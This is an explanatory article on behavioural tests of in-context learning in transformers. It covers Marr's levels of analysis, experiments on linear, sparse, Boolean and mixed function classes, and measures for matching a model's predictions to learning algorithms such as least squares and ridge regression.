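# Behavioural tests of in-context learning in transformers and what they can show

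## What counts as a behavioural test of in-context learning?

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to predict the output for a new input from examples in its prompt, while its weights stay fixed. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →". A language model that continues with "dog" has translated "chien", although the prompt contains no instruction to translate. The example pairs are called the context, and the new input, "chien", is called the query.

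A behavioural test of in-context learning uses only inputs and outputs. The researcher writes prompts, records the model's predictions, and compares them with the right answers or with the predictions of a known learning algorithm. An internal probe, by contrast, reads or alters the model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) or the components that produce them. Behavioural tests are easy to run and need no access to the weights. How much they can establish about how a model reaches its answers depends a good deal on the exact claim.

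Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) brought the term "in-context learning" into use in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which presented GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters. They meant that the prompt specifies the task, through an instruction, demonstrations or both. They typically supplied 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fitted into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. In a footnote, they left open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one from its training. They chose their vocabulary to cover both, so using the term does not imply that the model has learned a new task.

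Other researchers apply the term to any improvement in prediction from earlier text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measure it as the model's loss (its prediction error) at the 500th token of a text minus its loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. They acknowledge that this measure doesn't isolate specific behaviours. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, define it more broadly, as any sequence task in which context non-trivially lowers the loss. Their definition includes working out what a pronoun refers to, as a modest case, and few-shot translation, as a rather narrow one. This is a good account of what language models do with text, but it is little help in comparing a model with a learning algorithm, because an algorithm needs a dataset and a question, and an ordinary page of prose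 contains neither in a usable form. Such comparisons need the narrow sense, with example pairs and a query.

### From prompt to prediction

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process using a residual stream at each token position, which is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its own output to it.

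Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a small feed-forward network, or MLP. The attention heads operate in parallel and move information between positions. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted average of information from them, and adds the result to the stream. It sets the weights by comparing vectors called queries and keys, which are unrelated to the query of a prompt. The MLP processes each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token, and the scores into probabilities.

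In the translation prompt, the model makes its prediction from the residual stream at the last arrow, and only attention can carry information about maison and house to that position. The model's weights are the same for every prompt, so only the activations differ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, says the examples act like "temporary training data".

"Output" covers more than the single most likely token. A researcher can record the probability of each candidate answer or, where the model predicts numbers, the slope of the prediction as the query changes. Garg and colleagues compute such slopes by differentiating through the network, but this still counts as a behavioural measure because small changes to the query would reveal the same slopes. The reasoning that many current models write before they answer is also output, and it gives no direct view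 of the mechanism. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) regard such traces as an incomplete and unreliable record of the computation behind the answer.

### Tasks drawn from a function class

Researchers run behavioural tests on language models and on small transformers that they train from scratch only on constructed examples. The language models are trained to predict the next token in text, and learn to use examples as a by-product.

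To construct the examples, they first choose a function class, such as all linear functions of 20 inputs. Each member has the form f(x) = w·x, where x is a list of 20 numbers, w is a list of 20 weights, and the dot means "multiply pair by pair and add up". A distribution over the class fixes how likely each function is; for linear functions, one can draw every weight from a standard normal distribution. For each prompt the researcher draws one function f and several inputs, computes the outputs, and lays them out in a row:

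(x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xₖ, f(xₖ), x_query)

The model receives the pairs and the query but not w, and its prediction should be close to f(x_query). Training repeats this with a newly drawn function each time, so a model that always applied the same function would do badly.

Garg and colleagues say a model can learn the class in context, up to error ε, if its average loss over such prompts is at most ε. Because this is an average, a model can meet the threshold and still predict poorly on functions that the distribution seldom produces. The definition also does not depend on how the model works. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, point out that one can view ordinary least squares, a formula that involves no neural network, as an in-context learner of linear functions.

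A model trained from scratch need not handle text. Garg and colleagues' transformer, with 9.5 million parameters, takes vectors of numbers as input and returns a number. Such models are useful because the researcher chooses the training distribution and, for simple classes of function, can calculate the best possible prediction from a given prompt. No one can do this for a language model, because its training text contains an unknown mixture of tasks. "Chien" probably appears near "dog" in many of its training documents, for example, so a correct translation may depend more on memory than on the context.

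One remedy is to invent the labels. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) give language models of three to four billion parameters a dozen short sentences labelled foo or bar. Foo marks pleasant scenes, such as a gorgeous evening, and bar marks unpleasant ones, such as a rude waiter. The models cannot have memorised that pairing, but their ability to tell pleasant scenes from unpleasant ones still comes from pretraining.

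### The reference learners

To test whether a model predicts as a given algorithm does, researchers compare their predictions on the same prompts. They usually use five learning algorithms for comparison. In the formulas, X is the table of example inputs (one row per example), y is the list of their outputs, x is the query and ŷ is the prediction. Gradient descent, least squares and ridge regression all estimate weights ŵ and then predict ŷ = ŵ·x.

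- Nearest neighbours averages the outputs of the m examples whose inputs lie closest to the query: ŷ = (1/m) Σ yᵢ, with the sum over those m examples.
- Gradient descent starts from some weights, often all zero, and moves them step by step in the direction that most reduces the squared error on the examples: w ← w + 2α Xᵀ(y − Xw), where α sets the step size. This descent uses the examples in the prompt and is separate from the gradient descent that trained the transformer.
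- Least squares picks the weights with the smallest squared error: ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. With fewer examples than inputs the inverse does not exist and many sets of weights fit perfectly; the convention is then to take the smallest.
- Ridge regression adds a penalty λ on large weights: ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. As λ shrinks to zero, the result approaches least squares.
- The Bayes predictor has the lowest expected error, given the distribution from which tasks come. For squared error it is the mean of the output given the query and the examples D: ŷ = E[y | x, D].

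A case small enough to work by hand shows how they differ. The functions are linear with two inputs, the context contains one example, and the query is (1, 1).

| Learner | Prediction after the example (2, 0) → 4 | Prediction after the example (1, 0) → 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 4 | 2 |
| One gradient step from zero, α = 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Least squares, smallest weights | 2 | 2 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | 1.6 | 1 |

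Ridge regression and the single gradient step make the same prediction on the first prompt but different predictions on the second, where nearest neighbour matches least squares. A match on one prompt is therefore weak evidence for any one candidate, and a good test needs prompts on which the candidates' predictions differ.

The Bayes predictor has no row because its answer depends on the distribution assumed. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard result for weights drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero with variance τ², and outputs with normal noise of variance σ². The Bayes predictor is then ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ², which becomes least squares as the noise vanishes. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023)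 covers the case where every task comes from a finite list of weight vectors. The Bayes predictor then averages the vectors on the list, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. The same prompt can thus have two quite different Bayes-optimal answers, so a claim that a model is Bayesian needs to specify the distribution.

### Three levels and four claims

When a model's predictions closely track those of least squares, saying that the model "does least squares" can mean several things. A framework from the neuroscientist David Marr helps to distinguish them. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) complained that the sciences of vision described the behaviour of cells and of subjects without explaining it. In the earlier *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, he had called for four "nearly independent" levels of description, though the version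 in common use has three. The computational level concerns what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level concerns the machinery that carries out those steps.

Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level it adds, so the order of the items doesn't affect the total. The algorithm might add decimal digits from the right and carry, or work in binary, and either could run on metal wheels or on circuits. A customer who checks the receipts learns that the machine adds, but very little about how it does so.

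Applied to in-context learning, the levels help to separate four claims that writers often run together:

1. The model predicts well: its average error is low on a stated distribution of prompts.
2. It predicts as algorithm A does: on stated prompts its outputs lie close to A's, including where A is wrong.
3. It runs A: on the way to its output it goes through A's steps and computes A's intermediate quantities.
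4. It runs A in these components: particular heads or layers carry out particular steps.

Input-output evidence directly addresses the claims about accuracy and agreement with A, for the prompts tested and others from the same distribution. Neither claim implies the other, since a model could match nearest neighbours exactly and predict linear functions badly, or predict well but make errors where A does not. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called agreement in outputs weak equivalence. His strong equivalence, as Richardson and colleagues explain, also requires the same algorithm and functional architecture.

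The claim that a model runs A makes sense only if A is a procedure. "Least squares" names a result, which a model could reach by inverting a matrix, by taking many small gradient steps from zero, or by updating an inverse one example at a time, so anyone who claims that a transformer runs least squares must also say which procedure it uses. A behavioural test can refute such a claim, because if the model's outputs differ from A's by more than rounding error, it is not running A exactly on those prompts. Matching outputs don't prove the claim, since different mechanisms can give the same predictions.

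Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, are more hopeful. Following cognitive psychology, they list behavioural methods, such as analysing systematic errors, among the tools for studying the algorithmic level. These methods do seem able to narrow the candidate algorithms. But psychologists also use reaction times, and a standard transformer has no comparable measure within a single pass, because it runs through the same number of layers whether the problem is easy or hard.

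Akyürek and colleagues placed their comparisons of outputs at Marr's computational level and wrote that these left the algorithmic level open. Yet they described the aim of those comparisons as identifying the "kind of algorithms" at work, and concluded that transformers "implement" several of them. Agreement in outputs alone cannot support that conclusion, though they also had some preliminary evidence from decoding activations. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a paper on specialised models, still treats the mechanism of in-context learning as unsettled, even for the simple function classes on which it succeeds.

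Outputs can't test the last claim, about components, because different arrangements of heads could produce the same predictions. Gao and Gao intervened on activations and found the same computation in three language models, but the heads filling each role differed between models. Even within one model, singling out particular heads can be misleading. They identified heads that write the class of each example sentence into the token for its label, but removing six of these had no more effect than removing six random heads from the same layers. About twenty heads do this, and none of them accounts for more than 5% of the effect.

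## Which constructed functions can a transformer learn from examples?

Small transformers trained from scratch can learn linear functions, shallow decision trees, two-layer neural networks and simple logical rules from the examples in a prompt. They do no better than guessing on parity functions, whose output depends on whether an odd number of certain bits equal 1, although other algorithms solve some of these problems from the same number of examples. Most of this work follows a method that Garg and colleagues developed on linear functions.

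### Training on linear functions

Garg and colleagues used linear functions f(x) = w·x, where x has 20 entries, and drew every entry of w and x from a standard normal distribution. Each training prompt had 41 inputs, and the outputs contained no noise.

Each prompt supplies 41 training problems. Write Pⁱ for the first i pairs followed by the next input. The model M predicts an output for every such prefix, from an empty context up to 40 examples, and training minimises the average squared error over all the prefixes:

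(1/41) Σ (M(Pⁱ) − f(xᵢ₊₁))², with i running from 0 to 40

One pass through the network produces all 41 predictions. None of them can use the output it is meant to predict, because no position can attend to later ones.

The network has the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 12 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and vectors of 256 numbers. It uses a learned linear map instead of a vocabulary to turn each input into a 256-number vector. The same map converts the function's outputs, which are padded with 19 zeros to match the length of an input. A second map turns the network's final vector into a single number. Training ran for 500,000 steps of 64 new prompts, or about 32 million prompts, and took seven hours on one graphics card.

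The researchers trained the model with a curriculum. For the first 2,000 steps, all but five entries of every input were zero, and each prompt had 11 input-output pairs. Every 2,000 steps, they let one more entry be nonzero and added two pairs, reaching the full problem after 30,000 steps. The curriculum mainly made training faster. With 20 entries per input, training without it led to much the same accuracy but often took about four times as long. With 50 entries, the loss without it barely moved in 500,000 steps. Runs without a curriculum typically showed a long flat stretch and then a sudden drop in loss, so a model that has learned nothing by the end of training may only have needed more time.

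Garg and colleagues report squared error divided by 20, so a model that always answers zero scores 1. The benchmark is least squares. With k examples, for k below 20, the data fix w in only k directions, so the expected error of least squares is 1 − k/20, which is 0.5 after 10 examples and zero after 20. The transformer's error fell at a similar rate, to 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Nearest neighbours did far worse, as did an even simpler method that estimates w by averaging the products yᵢxᵢ.

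### Could the model have memorised its training functions?

The test prompts were certainly new, since 40 inputs of 20 entries contain 800 random numbers. But the model could in principle have stored the weight vectors from training and, for each new prompt, used the one that fitted best. If it uses v when the true vector is w, its expected normalised error is |v − w|²/20.

Garg and colleagues estimated how well this strategy could do. They drew 32 million random vectors, as many as were used to train the model, and measured how far new vectors were from the closest of these. The average error was 0.216, about 360 times the transformer's error after 40 examples. Random points in 20 dimensions are so far apart that even 32 million leave large gaps.

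They also trained models on a fixed list of weight vectors, with new inputs in every prompt. With 10,000 vectors on the list, the error on new functions was close to the original model's, whereas predicting with the best vector from such a list would give an error of about 0.5. Models trained with a list of 1,000 still did some learning in context.

These results rule out a model that retrieves a single stored vector, but not one that combines several, because any w can be written exactly as a linear combination of any 20 linearly independent vectors. However, finding the coefficients from the examples is itself a linear regression, so such a model would still be learning the function from its context.

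The argument does not identify the procedure that the model uses. It also does not show that the model's procedure does not depend on its training distribution, from which it could have learned that every function is linear and that weights centre on zero. Raventós and colleagues used noisy data to study the separate question of how many functions a model must be trained on before it stops favouring those functions. Nobody can repeat the calculation for a language model, because its training tasks are unknown.

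### Holding the context fixed and varying the query

It is hard to tell from an average error which function the model has learned from the examples in a particular prompt. To find out, Garg and colleagues kept the examples fixed and changed only the query, so that the model's prediction was a function of the query alone.

With fewer than 20 examples, the best prediction is w·x with w replaced by its projection, the part of w that the examples determine. For instance, if every example input had a zero in its third entry, the outputs would not depend on the third weight, and the best guess for that weight would be zero.

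The researchers moved the query outwards from the origin along a random line and plotted the predictions. The predictions lay close to the true function with 20 or 40 examples, and close to the projected one with 10. They matched less well for queries much longer than those in training. In a separate test, the error grew little when the researchers doubled the query's length or shrank it up to 16-fold, and rose slowly beyond that.

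They then computed the gradient of the prediction with respect to the query, which for a linear function is the weight vector. Over 1,280 prompts, the gradient pointed almost exactly along the projected w at every context length, and therefore along w with 20 or more examples. The researchers scaled both vectors to length one before comparing them, so this check tests only the direction of the weights. The plots also show their size, but for only three prompts. Together, the two checks are still good evidence that, for queries of ordinary length, the model's predictions are those of a linear function with nearly the right weights.

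### Prompts unlike those in training

Garg and colleagues also gave the trained model several kinds of out-of-distribution prompt. On ordinary prompts, its error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

| Change to the prompt | Normalised error |
|---|---|
| Inputs confined to a random 10-dimensional subspace | 0.036, 0.0014 and 0.00057 after 10, 20 and 40 examples |
| Inputs spread very unequally across directions | Matches least squares up to 10 examples, then levels off |
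| Random noise of variance 1 in the outputs | Close to least squares, except near 20 examples |
| Weights multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 2 or 3 | 0.0012, 0.0008, 0.0016 or 0.0278 after 40 examples |
| Inputs multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 2 or 3 | 0.30, 0.013, 0.043 or 0.58 after 40 examples |
| Each entry has the same sign in all examples, but not in the query | 0.062 and 0.004 after 20 and 40 examples |
| Query at right angles to every example input | Close to 1, the best possible |
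| Query identical to one of the examples | 0.001, 0.001 and 0.0005 after 10, 20 and 40 examples |

The test with fixed signs puts the query in a different region from all the examples. A method based on nearby examples would do badly there, so the fact that the transformer did not is good evidence that it doesn't use nearest neighbours. Its errors were still about three and seven times those on ordinary prompts, so Garg and colleagues are too generous when they describe the model as unaffected by the mismatch.

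With noisy outputs, the error of least squares peaks when the number of examples equals the number of input dimensions, because the fitted function then passes through every noisy point. The transformer's error peaks at the same place. Ridge regression would avoid this peak, but the model was trained only on noiseless data, so nothing in its training favoured ridge regression over least squares.

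In the subspace test, the inputs are linearly dependent when the prompt has between 10 and 20 examples, which hardly ever happens in training. The researchers concluded from the low error in this range that the model contains a valid procedure for orthogonalising its inputs, that is, for separating out what each one adds. The low error shows only that the model predicts accurately in this case.

Rescaled inputs produced the clearest failure. After 40 examples, least squares is exact at any scale, so a model with an error of 0.58 is not computing least squares on rescaled inputs. Results on these inputs also varied a lot between models that differed only in their random starting weights, even with 10 inputs. Larger models did better on the unequal and fixed-sign inputs, but Garg and colleagues found no clear trend with size for rescaled ones.

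### Sparse functions, networks and trees

The same recipe works for classes where least squares is a poor method. Garg and colleagues trained a separate transformer on each of three.

The functions in the first class are linear, with only 3 of the 20 weights nonzero. A learner that exploits this sparsity needs far fewer examples. The usual method is the Lasso, which pushes many weights to zero by adding a penalty on their absolute size to the squared error. The transformer's error was 0.58 after 5 examples and 0.09 after 10, compared with 0.62 and 0.08 for the Lasso. Least squares, which doesn't exploit sparsity, would still have an error of about 0.5 after 10 examples. The Lasso has no closed formula and must improve a first guess in many small steps, while the transformer answers in a single pass.

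The second class consists of neural networks with 100 hidden units. The researchers compared the transformer with a new network of the same shape, which they trained for 5,000 steps on the examples in the prompt. After 100 examples, both had an error of 0.17. The transformer could also handle linear functions, which it had not been trained on. Its errors after 20, 50 and 100 examples were 0.34, 0.05 and 0.01, similar to the 0.37, 0.04 and 0.003 of the network trained on the prompt. Least squares is exact from 20 examples on. So this transformer learns a linear function roughly as a neural network trained on the examples would, and does not find the shortcut that a model trained on linear functions finds.

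The transformer predicted the outputs of decision trees more accurately than two existing methods. Each tree checks the sign of one input entry at each of four steps, and the results select one of 16 stored values. After 100 examples, the transformer's error was 0.12, compared with 0.80 for a standard greedy method, which builds a tree one question at a time, and 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many trees. When the researchers gave these two methods only the signs of the inputs, which fully determine the tree's output, their errors fell to 0.50 and 0.31.

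The comparison is still uneven, because the transformer had trained on millions of trees of exactly this depth and with exactly this kind of question, while the other methods are built for trees in general. Garg and colleagues suggest that one might extract a new tree-learning algorithm from the network. But part of the transformer's advantage may come from having been trained on trees generated the same way as the test trees, which would help little on other data.

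### Boolean functions

*Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to classes of Boolean functions, which take a string of bits and return 0 or 1. Learning theorists have studied these classes for decades and know how many examples are needed to learn most of them, so a transformer's failure to learn one is easier to interpret.

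A conjunction returns 1 only if certain bits have certain values, for example if bit 2 is 1 and bit 6 is 0. A 3-term DNF returns 1 if at least one of three conjunctions does. A majority function returns the more common value among a hidden subset of bits. Threshold functions and halfspaces compare a weighted sum of the bits with a cut-off. The weights are −1, 0 or 1 for threshold functions and come from a wider range of whole numbers for halfspaces. A parity function returns 1 if an odd number of bits in a hidden subset equal 1.

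Most conjunctions return 0 on almost all random inputs, so a model that ignored the examples could be right 99% of the time. The researchers therefore altered the inputs so that at least 30% of the labels were 1. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for the last input in a prompt. Hyena, which uses long convolutions, and the LSTM, which uses recurrence, have no attention. The last column is for an ordinary feedforward network trained by gradient descent on the examples in the prompt.

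| Class (bits, inputs per prompt) | Transformer | Hyena | LSTM | Nearest neighbours | Network trained on the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions (28, 70) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.3 | 94.0 |
| 3-term DNFs (28, 100) | 95.2 | 96.0 | 95.5 | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| Majorities (28, 100) | 91.5 | 91.5 | 91.2 | 67.8 | 84.0 |
| Thresholds (28, 70) | 85.3 | 85.0 | 83.9 | 77.1 | 89.6 |
| Halfspaces (20, 70) | 86.4 | 86.9 | 84.6 | 70.0 | 90.6 |
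| Parities of 2 bits (10, 140) | 53.7 | 52.0 | 51.1 | 81.7 | 100.0 |
| Parities of 3 bits (20, 140) | 49.1 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 55.3 | 50.2 |
| Parities of any subset (20, 140) | 50.6 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 49.2 | 50.6 |

On conjunctions, the transformer needed about as few examples as the textbook algorithm. It still worked when the test conjunctions involved twice as many bits as those in training, and failed only when they involved more than about 80% of the input bits. Memorisation is again an unlikely explanation, because there are more than 22 trillion conjunctions of 28 bits, and training on a fixed set of 4,096 prompts was enough for nearly perfect accuracy on new prompts.

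The transformer's accuracy stalls below 95% on the classes in the middle of the table. For two of these, thresholds and halfspaces, the network trained on the prompt is about four points more accurate than the transformer. Bhattamishra and colleagues' own figures therefore contradict their claim that the transformer still beats the baselines on these classes.

A shortage of examples can't explain the failure on parity. Each example gives one linear equation about which bits belong to the hidden subset, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving such equations, needs far fewer than 140 of them for 20 bits. For parities of 2 bits out of 10, the network trained on the prompt was always right.

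Bhattamishra and colleagues left the cause open, but they found that the gradients used to update the transformer shrank almost to zero soon after training began, which did not happen with conjunctions. They also observed that Gaussian elimination is sequential, while a transformer processes its input in parallel. That difference may matter for the 20-bit classes, but it doesn't explain the result on the 10-bit class, where nearest neighbours reach 82%. They also trained transformers on inputs labelled by a nearest-neighbour rule, and the transformers learned to predict those labels perfectly. A transformer can therefore represent a solution that does much better than chance on 2-bit parities, but training seems not to find it.

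The best predictor the researchers found of which classes are hard was the average correlation between two random functions from a class, which measures how far they agree on random inputs. It is about 95% for conjunctions, 51% for 3-term DNFs, 21% for majorities and practically zero for parities. It seems plausible that training gets started more easily when the functions in a class are similar, because even a crude average of them predicts something. But the correlation is also practically zero for halfspaces, which the transformer predicts with 86% accuracy, so similarity cannot be the whole explanation.

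### Teaching sequences

The example inputs so far were random, but Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained models on prompts that begin with a teaching sequence, a short list of examples that only one function in the class fits. For a conjunction of k conditions, k + 2 examples are enough. Two of them satisfy every condition, with the irrelevant bits all set to 0 in one and all set to 1 in the other, so the bits that differ between them are the irrelevant ones. Each of the other k examples breaks a different condition.

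After these teaching sequences, transformers predicted perfectly in all five classes tested, including parities of a few bits. The parity result is less surprising than it looks, because the teaching sequence contains one example per relevant bit, with that bit at 1 and all others at 0. The model can therefore find the relevant bits from the positions of the 1s, without solving equations. A feedforward network trained on the teaching sequence alone still predicted poorly, because gradient descent does not take into account that the examples were chosen to be informative.

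A transformer has to learn from its own training how to use a teaching sequence. Transformers trained on random examples of conjunctions gained nothing from a teaching sequence, and those trained with teaching sequences did badly without one. A model trained on an equal mixture of the two handled both kinds of prompt almost optimally. Bhattamishra and colleagues concluded that it had learned two algorithms and switched between them. But the evidence is accuracy curves, and a single predictor that weighs both ways the prompt could have been generated would produce the same curves.

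### Is attention necessary?

On most Boolean classes the networks without attention did about as well as the transformer, and Hyena matched or slightly beat it on conjunctions, DNFs, majorities and halfspaces. All of them failed on parities. The transformer did better on the task with nearest-neighbour labels, scoring 100% against 85.5% for Hyena and 79.1% for the LSTM. Attention suits that task because it compares one input with all the earlier ones. The LSTM and a state-space model, a type of network that passes a running summary along the sequence, also fell behind on the linear functions of Garg and colleagues. These results cover only 2023 designs with one training recipe, but they show that learning simple function classes in context does not depend on attention, so success on such a class is not evidence for any particular attention-based mechanism.

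Researchers can also type bit strings into a language model. Bhattamishra and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B, all leading models in 2023, an instruction to find the rule and then a list of labelled bit strings. On conjunctions and majorities of up to 7 bits, the models matched or beat nearest neighbours, and GPT-4 was still slightly ahead at 15 bits. The researchers considered memorisation virtually impossible because there are 2¹²⁸ Boolean functions of 7 bits, but they drew their test functions from much smaller classes. There are only 2,187 conjunctions of 7 bits, since each bit must be 1, must be 0 or doesn't matter, and only 128 majorities. The task was still not trivial, because the prompt did not name the class, but the number of Boolean functions does not show that memorisation was virtually impossible.

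A second experiment gives firmer evidence about what training on text contributes. The researchers froze the weights of GPT-2, trained only a new input layer and a new output layer, and tested the model on the nearest-neighbour labels. The frozen GPT-2 was almost always right, while a network of the same size with frozen random weights did little better than chance. On conjunctions, the frozen GPT-2 did better than nearest neighbours but much worse than a fully trained transformer.

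### Several function families in one model

Language models handle many kinds of task, but each model described so far was trained on only one. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, trained single transformers on mixtures of function families. For each prompt, they drew a family and then a function from it.

In their simplest mixture all functions are linear with 10 inputs. The first weight is +3 in one family and −3 in the other, and the remaining weights are standard normal in both. This is one of the few mixtures for which the Bayes predictor is easy to compute. For a prompt P it is a weighted average of the Bayes predictors M₁ and M₂ of the two families:

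M(P) = β₁M₁(P) + β₂M₂(P)

Here β₁ and β₂ are the probabilities, given the examples, that the prompt comes from each family. Both start at one half, and the one for the correct family approaches 1 as the number of examples grows.

The transformer's errors followed this average almost exactly at every context length. Panwar and colleagues also gave it 20 queries after the same examples and solved for the weights implied by its answers. With no examples, the implied first weight was about 0, halfway between +3 and −3, and it moved towards the correct value as the context grew. When every example input had a zero in its first entry, the examples could not reveal the family, and the implied first weight stayed near 0. In a model trained on twice as many prompts from the +3 family as from the −3 family, it started at 1, matching the formula's (2/3)·3 + (1/3)·(−3) = 1.

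Transformers also learned more varied mixtures. A model trained on both ordinary and sparse linear functions did about as well on each as a specialist trained on that type alone. The same was true of models trained on linear functions and decision trees, or on decision trees and neural networks. A model trained on three linear families was slightly worse than the specialists on two of them at first, but it caught up before it had seen 20 examples.

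Panwar and colleagues take these results to undermine the idea that a model first recognises the task and then solves it, because the formula combines the two. The results show that a separate recognition step is unnecessary, but the network could still have one, since a network that first computed β₁ and β₂ and then combined two solutions would give identical outputs.

Whether a model learns a mixture can depend on details of training. In their first attempts with ordinary and sparse functions, the model behaved like least squares on both and ignored sparsity. The ordinary functions' outputs had a variance of 20 and the sparse functions' outputs a variance of 3, so errors on the ordinary functions dominated the loss. Either scaling the outputs to equal variance or drawing 87% of the prompts from the sparse family fixed this. The curriculum also mattered in the second case. Without it, the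 model had not learned to use sparsity after 500,000 steps but had by 800,000, so a researcher who stopped at the usual point would have wrongly concluded that transformers cannot learn this mixture.

### Nonlinear functions

Many nonlinear functions become linear after a change of inputs. For example, 2x + 5x² is linear in the features x and x². Panwar and colleagues used this to construct classes of nonlinear functions with a known Bayes predictor, which is least squares on the features. To succeed, a transformer has to learn the features during training and then estimate their weights from the examples in the prompt.

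Transformers came close to this predictor when the features were sine and cosine waves, products of two input entries, or a set of step functions, although the step functions required a network twice as deep. On random Fourier features, which are cosines of random weighted sums of the inputs, they did well with one or four inputs. With ten inputs, their error was much higher than the predictor's and hardly improved after about 15 examples. The number of features made much less difference than the number of inputs.

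The features seem to be fixed once training ends. Panwar and colleagues trained a model on functions built from one set of 20 products and then tested it on functions built from other products. Even when the two sets shared no products, the model's predictions stayed close to those of least squares on the training set's features, which was the wrong method for the new functions. The model learned a set of weights from its context. Greater task diversity, in the form of training on many different sets of features, improves a model's performance on new ones.

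The training distribution also determines which function a model predicts when several fit the examples. After training on a mixture of wave functions in which low frequencies were more common, a transformer given only a few examples predicted mostly low frequencies. When high frequencies were more common in training, it predicted mostly high ones. This mixture was harder to learn, and the model failed on it altogether when the highest frequency was 10 instead of 5.

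Theorists have recently tried to explain how a transformer could do regression on features. In *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026) specify by hand a network that fits polynomials of one variable. Its early attention layers multiply entries together to compute the powers 1, x, x², and so on, up to the polynomial's degree, for every input x. A final attention layer then estimates the coefficients and applies them to the query. The same design works for splines, which are curves pieced together from polynomials.

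Hsu and colleagues prove that this network's error on exact polynomials shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. That is slow for data without noise, since least squares recovers a polynomial of degree 4 exactly from five examples. The difference arises in the last layer, where the network uses a fixed matrix for how the features vary together on average over all prompts. Least squares instead computes how they vary together in the given prompt, and the two agree only when the prompt is long.

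They also trained networks on random polynomials of degree 4. The error fell with more examples and more training prompts, as the theory predicts, though it fell faster with training prompts than their bound requires. A network with ordinary softmax attention did about as well as one with the architecture of the construction, while one with purely linear attention scaled worse. The construction needs more attention heads as the context grows, but trained networks with four heads showed similar scaling, so the task probably needs fewer heads than the construction uses. These error curves don't show whether the trained networks compute powers of x.

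*Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions* (2025) studies transformers that update their weights on the examples of each new task. The functions to be learned apply a nonlinear curve to a single weighted sum of the inputs, and the curve may differ from task to task. The paper proves that the error approaches zero as the context grows, which earlier analyses of fixed-weight transformers had not shown for such functions. Because the weights change, this success does not count as in-context learning in the sense used here.

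## How are a model's predictions matched to a known learning algorithm?

To match a model to a learning algorithm, researchers need a measure of how much the model's predictions differ from the algorithm's, and prompts on which the candidate algorithms make different predictions.

### Why low error does not identify the algorithm

Least squares, a long run of gradient descent, and ridge regression with a tiny penalty all arrive at practically the same weights when given 20 noiseless examples of a linear function of 20 inputs. A transformer with almost no error on such contexts makes nearly the same predictions as all three, so its accuracy can't show which one it resembles.

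The same problem arises in research on vision. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, compared image classifiers as models of human recognition and pointed out that accurate classifiers must mostly agree on ordinary test images. They imagine a classifier that tells pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. Such a classifier could be more accurate than another but a worse model of human recognition.

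Contexts with fewer examples than input dimensions are more informative. Suppose the only example is x = (1, 1) with output 1. Any weights that add up to 1 fit it perfectly, including (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (3, −2), so a learner's choice among them reveals its bias. Least squares takes the smallest weights, (0.5, 0.5), while a learner biased towards sparse functions would take (1, 0) or (0, 1). For the query (1, 0), least squares predicts 0.5 and the sparse learner predicts 1 or 0, so this query distinguishes them.

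There is one case in which accuracy does fix the predictions. Let M be the model's prediction, y the true output, and B the prediction of the Bayes predictor for the distribution that supplies the test prompts. Then

E(M − y)² = E(B − y)² + E(M − B)²

The cross term vanishes because B is the mean of y for any given context and query. The model's error therefore exceeds the lowest possible error by its average squared difference from the Bayes predictor. A network trained close to the lowest possible error must predict almost as the Bayes predictor does, whatever its mechanism, so a match on the training distribution shows little more than that training succeeded. A network with a higher error can differ from the Bayes predictor in many ways, so comparing it with other algorithms provides new information.

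### Two measures of agreement

Akyürek and colleagues introduced two measures for such comparisons. In their notation, a learning algorithm A takes a context D and returns a predictor, whose answer to the query x is A(D)(x). The squared prediction difference between two algorithms is

SPD(A₁, A₂) = E[(A₁(D)(x) − A₂(D)(x))²]

where the average runs over contexts and queries. Either algorithm can be the transformer. The true output does not appear in the formula, so two learners that make the same mistakes have a difference of zero.

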